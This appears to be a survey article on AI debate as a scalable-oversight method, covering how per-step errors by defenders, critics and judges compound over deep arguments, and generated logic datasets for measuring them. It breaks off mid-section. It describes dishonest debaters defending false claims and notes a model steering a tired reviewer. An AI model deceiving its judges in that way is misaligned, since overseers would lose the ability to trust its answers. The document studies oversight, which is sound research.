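# Synthetic Reasoning Tasks of Controlled Depth as Tests of Error Compounding in AI Debate

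## Debate, argument depth and problems with known answers

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Two models argue for opposing verdicts on a claim, and a weaker judge, a person or a smaller model, decides who wins. Debate belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which studies how a weak supervisor can get reliable answers from a strong system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries only to maximize its own chance of winning.

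These rules don't reward honesty directly. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only a small point about passports instead of comparing two destinations. If the first debater responds by switching to Hawaii, that debater should lose, because the switch concedes that Alaska was not the best answer.

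The same narrowing could apply to work that a judge could never review in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes a change to a large program while a second model reviews it. The judge then has to understand one claim about one piece of the code. In 2018 no model could argue in fluent prose, so Irving and colleagues ran their first test on images of handwritten digits. Each debater committed to a digit, and the two took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater chose the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the images.

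A result like that needs a baseline, since a judge might learn just as much from one expert as from two. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer to the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it with human experts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Their judges, who could not read the story under discussion, reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. Forcing a consultant to defend a wrong answer arguably makes the baseline too easy to beat, so in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the consultant defend its own answer.

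The evidence on debate is still mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges, while consultancy made little difference (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Results varied among AI judges. In one configuration, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

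(Some papers also use the word "debate" for several models that discuss a problem and then vote. That procedure has no judge, and the name for it here is multi-agent discussion.)

### One path through the tree

Any answer worth debating rests on an argument tree, which consists of the main claim, the subclaims that support it, the subclaims that support those, and so on down to claims the judge can check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a tree in which each claim splits into *q* subclaims, and a rule known to everyone computes the truth of the claim from the truth of its subclaims. After *d* levels of splitting, the judge can settle each remaining claim by answering a single question. The full tree therefore has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> claims at the bottom, or 4,096 with four subclaims per claim and six levels. A debate follows a single path down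 that tree, with one choice of subclaim at each of the six levels, so the judge checks only one of the 4,096 claims.

For example, suppose a debater states how many primes there are below some large number. Irving and colleagues have the debater also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks a wrong one. They repeat this with the chosen half until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty halvings.

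Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, work through a version small enough to do by hand. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, it claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then that there are two primes above 5 and up to 10. The last claim is easy to check, since 7 is the only such prime. Barnes and colleagues first tried free-form exchanges, but found that the dishonest debater could keep dodging the weak part of its case. In the format they settled on for physics questions, each debater supports a claim with two to four subclaims, the debate moves to one disputed point, and the process repeats up to a depth limit.

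A single path through an argument tree can provide evidence about thousands of unexamined claims because an adversary chose it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes described one debater as having a tree in its head while the other walks down it in search of a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent with every incentive to find a flaw arrives at a sound leaf, that is evidence that the whole tree is sound. Barnes also distinguished the argument tree from the game tree, which contains every reply the debaters could have made at every point. The two are related, but only the argument tree records which claims support which.

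Irving and colleagues proved that when both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the question. Without debaters, the same judge could settle only the far easier problems solvable in polynomial time.

### Depth, rounds and length

Argument depth is the number of levels from the original claim down to the claim the judge finally checks. It is easy to confuse with the number of speaking rounds or the length of the transcript, but the three can vary independently.

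*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways to debate the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. In one, the debaters start at the output and descend gate by gate, so a circuit 100 layers deep takes about 100 moves. In the other, one debater writes down the value of every gate, and the opponent points to a single gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the judge then needs to read at most 13 bits: ten to identify the gate and three for the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs. This second debate takes only two speeches even if the faulty gate is sixty layers below the output, and the judge reads almost none of its long transcript.

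A debate can also run long without going deeper into the argument. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judge chose when to stop and sessions averaged about 1,000 words, but no rule required the debaters to move from a claim to its support. Researchers at Anthropic, describing their 2023 debate experiments, rejected an explicit tree and had the judge weigh one linear transcript as a whole. Extra rounds in such a format may add evidence or only repetition.

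We therefore can't infer the effect of argument depth from findings about the number of rounds. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models through debate and found that an additional round could make up for a weaker judge. Neither experiment varied the number of levels of support between the answer and the point the judge examined.

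Depth also depends on how the debaters divide the argument. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can turn a long sequential argument into a shallow tree by stating the conclusion of the first half, choosing which half to dispute, and repeating this on the chosen half. A chain of 1,000 inferences then needs only about ten levels. However, the debaters have to make and dispute claims about midpoints far from anything the judge can check.

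### Why single steps matter, and why they are hard to see

All of this assumes that the debaters choose well. Suppose a false claim rests on four subclaims and only one of them is false. The opponent has to challenge that one. If it challenges another, the debate ends at a true statement, the judge confirms it, and the false claim wins. When the rules allow the debate to follow only one path, good play later on cannot undo the mistake. The defender of a true claim can also err by supporting it with a false subclaim, and the judge can misjudge the final statement.

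Irving and colleagues acknowledged that no practical system will play optimally, and left open whether nearly optimal play would still favour the truth. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 theorem requires the opponent to work out for itself which subclaims are flawed, which may take far more computation than writing them did. In the extreme case, called an obfuscated argument, neither the author nor the opponent can efficiently locate the fatal flaw. A debate over a deeper tree contains more such choices. Whether debate can handle long arguments therefore depends heavily on how often debaters and judges err at one step and how those errors combine.

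Natural questions reveal very little about how errors compound in a debate, because only the final answer has a label. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions on science fiction stories, where the dataset records the correct answer but nothing about the arguments for it. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics and counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference. Their judge also ruled only on the answer. From these labels, researchers can't tell whether a wrong verdict came from a bad challenge near the top of the argument or a misreading at the bottom, or whether a right verdict came from two errors that cancelled out.

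Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistaken verdicts in human debates and attributed 46% of them to the honest debater, who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had ended the session too early. These findings are useful for improving a protocol, but they don't yield an error rate per step. Calculating one requires counting the steps at which someone could have gone wrong, and a debate about a short story has no agreed list of steps.

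### A problem with a known answer

Computer-generated logic problems do have such a list. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, built a generator that makes up a few facts and rules, derives everything that follows from them, and writes the result in simple English with a true-or-false question. A problem in that style might read as follows.

- Facts: Bo is round. Bo is cold. Bo is quiet.
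- Rules: Round and cold things are rough. Rough and quiet things are kind. Kind things are green.
- Question: Is Bo green?

Bo is round and cold, therefore rough; rough and quiet, therefore kind; kind, therefore green. With the conclusion at the top, the proof looks like this:

```
Bo is green                  (kind things are green)
└── Bo is kind               (rough and quiet things are kind)
    ├── Bo is quiet          fact
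    └── Bo is rough          (round and cold things are rough)
        ├── Bo is round      fact
        └── Bo is cold       fact
```

The drawing is also an argument tree, with its deepest facts three levels below the claim. Anyone who applies the rules one at a time needs all three steps. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) calls such a step mandatory because it occurs in every proof, relative to a stated set of rules. A judge too weak to chain the rules together can still check whether "Bo is cold" is on the list.

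Now delete "Bo is cold". Nothing else on the list makes Bo cold, so Bo is no longer provably rough, kind or green. Clark and colleagues count whatever does not follow as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. (A debate over whether "Bo is green" *follows from the list* would come out the same way without the convention.)

A debater who has to defend "Bo is green" anyway must make at least one assertion that fails a check against the list. Only one rule concludes "green", and it requires Bo to be kind. Only one rule concludes "kind", and it requires Bo to be quiet, which is on the list, and rough, which is not. The only way to derive "rough" requires Bo to be round and cold, so the defender ends up asserting that Bo is cold, which is not on the list. The defender could stop earlier by inventing a rule, such as "all quiet things are kind", but that rule would be false, and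 checking the list would reveal this just as quickly.

If the defender sticks to the listed rules, the opponent has two real choices, first between challenging "rough" and "quiet", and then between challenging "cold" and "round". An opponent that picked at random would reach the missing fact one time in four. Otherwise, the judge would check a true fact and the false claim would win. Because a program can work out the truth of every claim in the tree beforehand, an experimenter can identify which choice lost the debate. Over thousands of problems, some much deeper than this one, the experimenter can count how often the opponent had to choose between a true subclaim and a false one, which is the missing denominator, and how often it chose wrongly.

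Bo's world has a complete list of facts, each word has one meaning, and anyone can check whether a premise is missing. An argument about a medical treatment or a large piece of software has none of these properties. Can problems like Bo's measure how errors at single steps add up over a deep debate, and would the results still hold for real arguments?

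## Ways in which errors can accumulate along an argument

How errors at single steps accumulate depends on what happens after each error. A reasoner that errs at one step in twenty may be right either 60% or 91% of the time after ten steps. Let *e* be the step error rate, the chance of a mistake at one step when all earlier steps were correct, and let *d* be the number of steps.

In the harshest model, any error is fatal, just as one invalid line spoils a formal proof. The reasoner gets all *d* steps right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup>, which is about 0.60 when *e* = 0.05 and *d* = 10. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to show how much a small gain in accuracy per step matters. The chance of a flawless run drops below one half at the 14th step when accuracy per step is 95%, and at the 69th when it is 99%.

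Errors can also cancel. Suppose someone keeps track of whether a light is on while other people press the switch. Missing one press gives the wrong answer, but missing a second corrects it. If *p* is the chance of being right so far, the chance after one more step is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. Each step shrinks the gap between *p* and one half by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. The gap starts at one half, so accuracy after *d* steps is 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2*e*)<sup>*d*</sup>, or about 0.67.

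A reasoner that makes an error at some step may then guess between the two possible answers and be right half the time. If it errs with probability *e* at each of *d* steps, its overall accuracy is 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup>, or about 0.80 when the chance of making no errors is about 0.60.

Finally, a reasoner may notice its mistakes. Let *r* be the correction rate, the chance that it corrects an existing error at the next step. The chance of being right after one more step is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. Accuracy settles where new errors and corrections balance, at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *r* = 0.5 this is about 0.91, and accuracy gets close to that level within a few steps and stays there.

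| After an error | Accuracy after *d* steps | *e* = 0.05, *d* = 10 | Very long arguments | *e* that gives 80% accuracy at *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument fails | (1 − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup> | 0.60 | 0 | 0.022 |
| The yes/no value flips | 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2*e*)<sup>*d*</sup> | 0.67 | 1/2 | 0.025 |
| The reasoner guesses | 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup> | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.050 |
| The reasoner corrects it with probability *r* = 0.5 per step | *r*/(*r* + *e*) + (*e*/(*r* + *e*))(1 − *r* − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup> | 0.91 | *r*/(*r* + *e*) | 0.125 |

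The last column shows why final accuracy alone cannot determine *e*. A model that gets 80% of ten-step problems right may make a mistake at one step in 45 or one step in eight.

Testing at several depths helps distinguish the ways errors accumulate, because accuracy may fall toward zero, level off at one half, or level off above one half. But even a complete accuracy curve can't distinguish flipping from guessing. A guess is wrong only half the time, so a reasoner that guesses at 10% of steps has the same accuracy at every depth as one that flips the value at 5% of steps. Telling them apart requires checking the intermediate steps.

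### Errors by the defender, the critic and the judge

Three participants in a debate can err, and their errors have different effects. The derivation below is a simple illustration and doesn't come from a published paper.

In a debate that follows one path down an argument tree for *d* levels, the defender supplies the subclaims, and the critic (the opposing debater) picks which one to dispute. Assuming that the subclaims would establish the claim if they were all true, a false claim always rests on at least one false subclaim.

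- *a* is the chance, per level, that the defender of a true claim supports it with a false subclaim.
- *s* is the chance, per level, that the critic picks a false subclaim when the current claim is false.
- *j* is the chance that the judge misreads the last claim.

To expose a false claim, the critic has to pick a false subclaim at every level and the judge has to read the last one correctly. This happens with probability of about *s*<sup>*d*</sup>(1 − *j*). A true claim survives if the defender never asserts a false subclaim and the judge reads the last claim correctly, which gives about (1 − *a*)<sup>*d*</sup>(1 − *j*). (The opponent that chose at random in Bo's world had *s* = 1/2 at two levels, hence its one chance in four.)

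When *s* = 0.95, *a* = 0.01, *j* = 0.02 and *d* = 8, the debate upholds 90% of true claims but catches only 65% of false ones, even though the critic is right 19 times out of 20.

The judge's error rate matters much less here than the critic's, because the judge rules only once. Halving the judge's error rate raises the share of false claims caught from 65% to 66%, while halving the critic's raises it to 80%. To catch 90% of false claims at this depth, the critic would have to miss no more than about 1% of the time per level. How hard that is depends partly on how many of the subclaims are false, which in turn depends on the form of the support.

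These formulas assume independence, meaning that each rate is the same at every level and on every problem, whatever has happened before. They also assume that the debate never returns from a wrong branch. But a defender who escapes onto a true subclaim might still make a mistake further down, and a critic might overlook a mistake by an honest defender. Allowing for both, and for lucky misreadings by the judge, changes the results only to 67% and 92%. The no-return assumption therefore has little effect at these rates, and the independence assumption is a bigger concern.

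A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. If half the claims are true, the debate above reaches the right verdict 78% of the time. A debate with a flawless critic and a defender that erred at 6.5% of levels would have the same accuracy. An experimenter has to at least score true and false claims separately, and preferably estimate each error rate from the transcripts.

Extra steps have a very different effect when each one is a new test of the original claim. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse how a person can review a single model's claim through a series of small checks. In their running example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer checks randomly drawn requirements, for example that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails.

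Let *q* be an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* a lower bound on the chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). These bounds multiply over rounds, so a longer review lets fewer false claims through. But a true claim can also fail in any round, and its chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

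In one worked case, *q* is 0.20 and the model always answers adequately. The person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round. Suppose the reviewer wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. According to the bounds, any review of two to eleven rounds meets both targets.

Zhang and colleagues don't need to assume that rounds are independent, but their bounds have to hold after every possible history, including one in which the model has been steering a tired reviewer. Their simulations involved no people, so nobody yet knows what value of *c* a real reviewer could sustain.

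Debate differs because a debater who moves down a level leaves the other branches behind, whereas their reviewer returns to the same claim each round and gets a new chance to catch it. Repeating the debate could provide some of the same protection. With the rates above, running two eight-level debates and rejecting the claim if either one exposes a falsehood would catch 88% of false claims and uphold 82% of true ones. This calculation assumes that the critic's misses in the two debates are unrelated. If the critic overlooks the same flaw both times, the second debate adds little.

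### Are errors independent?

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this question. It tests 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks built around formal proofs that a program can check. Two of the tasks are especially relevant.

In the masking task, the model received 300 correct proofs, with a median length of 25 lines, in which some formulas and rule names were blanked out. It had to fill every blank so that the whole proof was valid. In the checking task, the model read 300 complete proofs with a median length of 29 lines, half of them faulty. It had to decide whether each proof was correct and, if not, identify the first error.

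Masking accuracy ranged from 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 5% for GPT-4o. The four best models lost little or no accuracy on longer proofs. The 14 weakest declined steeply, and nearly all were close to zero by 30 to 35 lines. Checking accuracy fell much less with length. The best models stayed above 80% at every length with enough data to plot, up to about 50 lines, and the weaker models declined only modestly. Length also made little difference on a separate set of proofs with a median of about 72 lines. However, strong models struggled on a challenge set whose proofs ran to hundreds of lines and had more deeply nested assumptions.

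Arkoudas and Batzoglou explain the difference with the fatal-error model. Filling 60 blanks and approving a correct 60-line proof both require 60 successes. If a model fills each blank correctly 99% of the time, it completes about 55% of the proofs. If it judges each line correctly 99.9% of the time, it approves 94% of them. They suggest that checking has the lower error rate because the model only has to recognize a valid step, while filling a blank requires it to produce one.

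Faulty proofs are even easier to check in one respect, because the checker can stop at the first error. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of sound lines and has a 1% chance of missing the first error, it finds that error without an earlier false alarm about 90% of the time, even when the error is on line 100.

These rates are illustrative, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou did not measure them. With an error rate of 0.1% per line, accuracy would fall by about five percentage points over 50 lines, which would be hard to see in their data. The nearly flat checking curves are therefore compatible with independent errors but are a weak test of independence. But they make it plausible that a defender, who has to produce subclaims, errs more often than a judge of similar ability, who only has to assess one.

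Results from a harder ProofGrid task, in which models wrote entire proofs, pose a further problem for the simple formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took the proofs by the nine best models that contained a logical error and picked one faulty step from each proof. They then showed each step by itself to the model that had written it and asked whether the conclusion followed. The answer was no for all 928 steps.

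Most of the errors were elementary. GPT-5.2, for instance, inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". All the sampled steps were invalid, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. But the models also gave suitable counterexamples, which rejecting everything would not explain. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it reliably while writing a long proof.

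Asking the models about those steps one at a time would have given an estimate of zero for *e*, but the same models made between 0.9 and 4.0 logical errors per hundred lines inside their proofs. Experimenters therefore have to measure each rate in the setting where the participant works, with the rest of the argument in view. The result is still encouraging for debate, because a critic or judge who examines a step by itself may catch an error that an equally capable defender made.

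The errors were also clustered. Claude Opus 4.5 made about 1,659 logical errors, but they were all in 91 of its 300 proofs. If the errors had fallen at random over proofs of equal length, only about one proof would have had none. GPT-5.2 made 138 errors in 58 proofs, while random placement would have spread them over about 111. Some of this clustering surely reflects differences in length and difficulty between the problems, and those differences alone make (1 − *e*)<sup>*d*</sup> misleading when *e* is an average over all the problems.

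Early errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without intermediate reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. By turn 100, accuracy had fallen even when the history contained no errors, and the larger the share of errors, the further it fell.

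A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. This measure therefore differs from *e*, which applies only while every earlier step is right. The decline in accuracy after an error-free history means that *e* can rise with depth. The further decline after a history containing errors affects how accurately the model continues after a mistake, so it matters for any account of error accumulation that allows recovery. Larger models were just as vulnerable to their own earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by them. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

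### Success rates on long tasks

A related dispute concerns AI agents that work on long practical tasks. The research organization METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and measured how their success rates fall as the tasks take humans longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where minutes measure how long a human would take. This is the fatal-error model with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

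Under the model, an agent that succeeds on half of tasks of one length should succeed on 80% of tasks about a third as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated the 50% length at 59 minutes and the 80% length at 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model fit humans less well: they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but noted that the human data mixed people of different ability.

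Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new fit to METR's data had added a parameter *k*, which equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls over time. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, so agents apparently became less likely to fail the longer they worked on a task.

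But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that a model never errs on half the problems and makes a fatal error at 10% of steps on the other half. The average error rate at the first step is 5%. After ten steps, 67% of the attempts are still sound, compared with 60% if every problem had an error rate of 5%. The failure rate on each problem is constant, but the average across the remaining attempts falls because attempts at the hard problems fail first.

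The formula for this mixture is 1/2 + (1/2)(0.9)<sup>*d*</sup>, the same as the flipping model's with *e* = 0.05. So even a perfectly precise accuracy curve could not show whether errors are cancelling out or some problems are just harder.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a more general version of this point for the curves that METR uses. Even a hazard that rises during each task can produce a curve on which it seems to fall. As a remedy, Zhao proposes running the same task more than once. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally demanding two-hour task. If two successes at the shorter task are more likely, the hazard must be rising.

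This comparison gave no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the first data release, it suggested a rising hazard. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Zhao also had to assume that repeated runs are independent, that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour.

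That last assumption cannot be verified with METR's data, because each task appears at only one length. Zhao therefore calls for experiments that run the same task repeatedly at several lengths, which would also let researchers plant errors and see whether the agent recovers. Tasks that come in several lengths are hard to find in practical software work but easy to generate in logic. For example, asking whether Bo is kind instead of whether Bo is green shortens the proof by one step without changing any fact or rule.

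## How rule-based and kinship problems are generated

Researchers use generators to produce thousands of problems at chosen depths. Some generators draw facts and rules at random and then compute what follows. Others start from a finished proof and write the problem around it. The choice of method determines what a false claim looks like and how much control an experimenter has over the shape of the argument.

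### Random rules and their consequences

Clark and colleagues took the random approach in RuleTaker, the 2020 dataset whose style Bo's problem imitates. For each problem, the generator picks a handful of names and attributes, then uses them to write up to 16 random facts and a few rules, each with one or two conditions. The vocabulary has to be small because two rules form a chain only if the conclusion of one is a condition of the other. A second type of problem replaces the people with animals and adds relations such as chasing and liking.

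The generator then applies every rule wherever it fits, adds the conclusions to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. A fact from the original list has depth 0. Any other true statement gets the depth of its shallowest proof, so in Bo's world "rough" has depth 1, "kind" 2 and "green" 3. The generator can't set the depth in advance, so if a set of rules turns out to be too shallow, it discards the set and tries again.

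From each remaining set, the generator takes one true statement at every depth and negates another statement of the same depth to make a false question. It adds an equal number of questions about statements that don't follow, and negates half of those to make their label "true". A set with a target depth of five yields up to 24 questions. True and false answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

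For unprovable statements, Clark and colleagues instead define the depth label as the level at which the attempted proof first fails. Without "Bo is cold", the attempt to prove that Bo is green fails three levels down, so the label is 3. If "Bo is quiet" were also missing, the attempt would fail at the second level and the label would drop to 2, even though the rules are the same.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) extended this data in *ProofWriter* by attaching every possible proof to each provable question. The proofs include intermediate conclusions, which can serve as ready-made subclaims in a debate. Some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs. *ProofWriter* also repaired errors in the original data, including a few rule sets that allowed more than one valid assignment of truth values. Juran and colleagues later audited the dataset and could re-derive the answers to all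 11,376 true-or-false questions they translated.

For many unprovable statements, Tafjord and colleagues also searched for every fact that would, on its own, make the statement provable. A debater defending such a statement could assert any one of these facts, so the list gives the simplest lies available. The lists may need recomputing, because the one in the paper's own example is incomplete. For "Dave is rough", it contains only "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart". It should also include "Dave is white", because under the rules all white people are smart and all smart people are rough.

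Random generation has two side effects that matter for an experiment. It fills problems with irrelevant facts, which Juran and colleagues found make up 85–90% of the facts in a ProofWriter problem. It also produces many questions that share the same facts and rules. The closed-world set with questions up to depth 5 has about 100,000 questions but only 4,935 sets of facts and rules, or about 20 questions per set. Someone who misreads one rule may get several of those questions wrong, so questions from the same set should not be treated as independent trials.

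### Closed and open worlds

ProofWriter has two versions. One keeps RuleTaker's closed-world assumption, and the other makes an open-world assumption, under which a statement is false only if its negation can be proved, and unknown if neither can be proved. Without "Bo is cold", "Bo is green" is false and "Bo is not green" is true in the closed-world version, but both are unknown in the open-world version. For "Bo is green" to be false in the open-world version, the list would need an addition, such as the rule "quiet things are not green".

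Closed-world problems can also contain rules with negative conditions, which hold whenever the positive statement can't be proved. Clark and colleagues note that this can be counterintuitive. Given only the rule that my car doesn't work if it has no gas, a solver concludes that my car doesn't work, because it can't prove that the car has gas. If the problem also stated that the car has gas, the solver would no longer reach that conclusion.

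Negative conditions are awkward in a debate because a weak judge can't check them by looking at the list. To confirm that Bo is *not* provably kind, someone has to eliminate every chain of rules that ends in "kind". ProofWriter's proofs mark such a condition as unproved and stop there. An experimenter could let the opponent respond with a proof of the positive statement, which reverses the debaters' roles for the rest of the argument. It is simpler to use the half of the RuleTaker data that has no negation.

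The closed-world and open-world conventions also give the honest debater different roles. In a closed world, a debater arguing that "Bo is green" is false usually has no proof to present and can only look for the gap in the opponent's argument. In an open-world problem whose answer is "false", the negation has a proof, so the honest debater can build its own argument tree. If an experiment mixes the two kinds of problem, a difference in accuracy between true and false claims may reflect this difference in roles.

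### Chains with steps that a program can grade

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which moved attention from the final answer to the individual steps. Each problem starts from a single line of categories, such as cats, carnivores, mammals and vertebrates, some of which have a property. The generator places an individual somewhere on the line and moves up one, three or five steps to a category or property, which the question is about. Because the line never forks, there is exactly one proof. In the main version, the categories have invented names such as "wumpus" so that models can't rely on facts about real categories learned in training.

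In the first problems, each property appeared in only one sentence, so a model could tell whether Alex was hot by finding the sentence about heat and checking it for the word "not". InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got nearly every label right on these problems. Saparov and He removed this shortcut by adding a distractor sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category. Debates built from generated problems need a check for similar shortcuts, because a judge who can guess the label from the wording can answer without following the debate.

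The sentences follow a grammar simple enough for a program to translate a model's written reasoning back into logic. The program then checks whether each step follows from what came before, takes only one rule application, and belongs to the proof. Suppose the question is whether Fae the cat is herbivorous, and the rules are that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but skips "Fae is a carnivore". Going from "Fae is a carnivore" to "Fae is a mammal" is a valid single step, but it doesn't help to prove whether Fae is herbivorous. Inventing the rule that every carnivore is a cat is invalid.

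In one failed proof, InstructGPT correctly inferred that Alex was a dumpus. The text stated that no dumpus is hot, which settled the question. Instead of using that rule, the model noted that dumpuses are vumpuses, followed the chain of categories up to its end, invented a rule that led back down, and concluded that Alex was feisty. Its first departure from the correct proof was a valid inference, which was the most common way for the best model's incorrect proofs to first go wrong. A grader that looked only for false statements would have placed the error several steps too late.

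That distinction matters when estimating step error rates for a debate. A defender who strays from the proof makes no false assertion for the critic to attack, but also never establishes the claim. Saparov and He's published scores count a proof as correct if it contains some acceptable path from the premises to the conclusion, even if it also contains invalid steps. Step error rates therefore have to come from the grades of individual steps, not the share of correct proofs.

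### Starting from the proof

A proof that runs in a single line gives the critic no branches to choose between, and RuleTaker leaves the number of branches to chance. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), which lets the user set both depth and branching. Its generator starts a proof tree with one inference, placing the conclusion at the top and the premises underneath. To make the tree deeper, it finds a rule that can use the current conclusion as a premise and places the new conclusion on top. To make the tree wider, it picks a statement at the bottom and adds an inference that supports it.

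Once the tree has the right shape, the generator fills it with random content, such as an earthquake, a hamburger or a person named Peter. The statements at the bottom become the given facts, the statement at the top becomes the hypothesis, and everything in between is the gold proof. This problem is labeled "proved". For "disproved" problems, the generator negates the hypothesis and keeps the proof. For "unknown" problems, it deletes some of the facts.

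The last step is to hide the proof among distractors. FLD uses three types: sentences that resemble a real premise in logical form, real sentences with a word changed, and facts from a second proof tree with an irrelevant conclusion. A reasoner who starts from the third type can make several valid deductions before finding that they are irrelevant.

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, made the distractors harder in FLD×2, the successor to FLD. Each distractor now resembles a real premise but is missing something needed to use it. In Bo's world, the rule "kind things are green" might get the companion "kind and tall things are green", which is useless unless Bo is also tall. FLD×2 also has about 50 inference rules, against 13 in FLD, and a vocabulary of around 100,000 words. It was built to train models,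 and the distractors seem to have helped. Leaving them out lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on logic benchmarks from 52.2 to 49.9, a larger drop than removing any other feature caused.

Near misses of this kind would suit a debate because they give a dishonest defender something plausible to cite. FLD's richer logic is less convenient because its rules include proof by contradiction, in which the reasoner assumes something and derives a contradiction from it. A subclaim inside such a proof may hold only under the assumption, so a judge can't assess it without knowing what the argument has assumed. Sampling a proof also guarantees only that the hypothesis has at least one proof with that shape, and other proofs may avoid some of its steps.

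### Deep problems with one planted gap

None of these datasets asks for more than about eight steps. ProLong, from Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, goes much further. Its problems are small programs in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and then asks whether a query follows. One of the paper's examples concerns an employee's access to a computer system. In English, its proof looks like this:

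```
Alice may access the HR portal
├── Alice has completed security training          fact
└── the HR portal is approved for Alice
    ├── the HR portal is an authorized system      fact
    └── Alice is verified
        └── Alice has passed a background check
            └── Alice's identity is confirmed      fact
```

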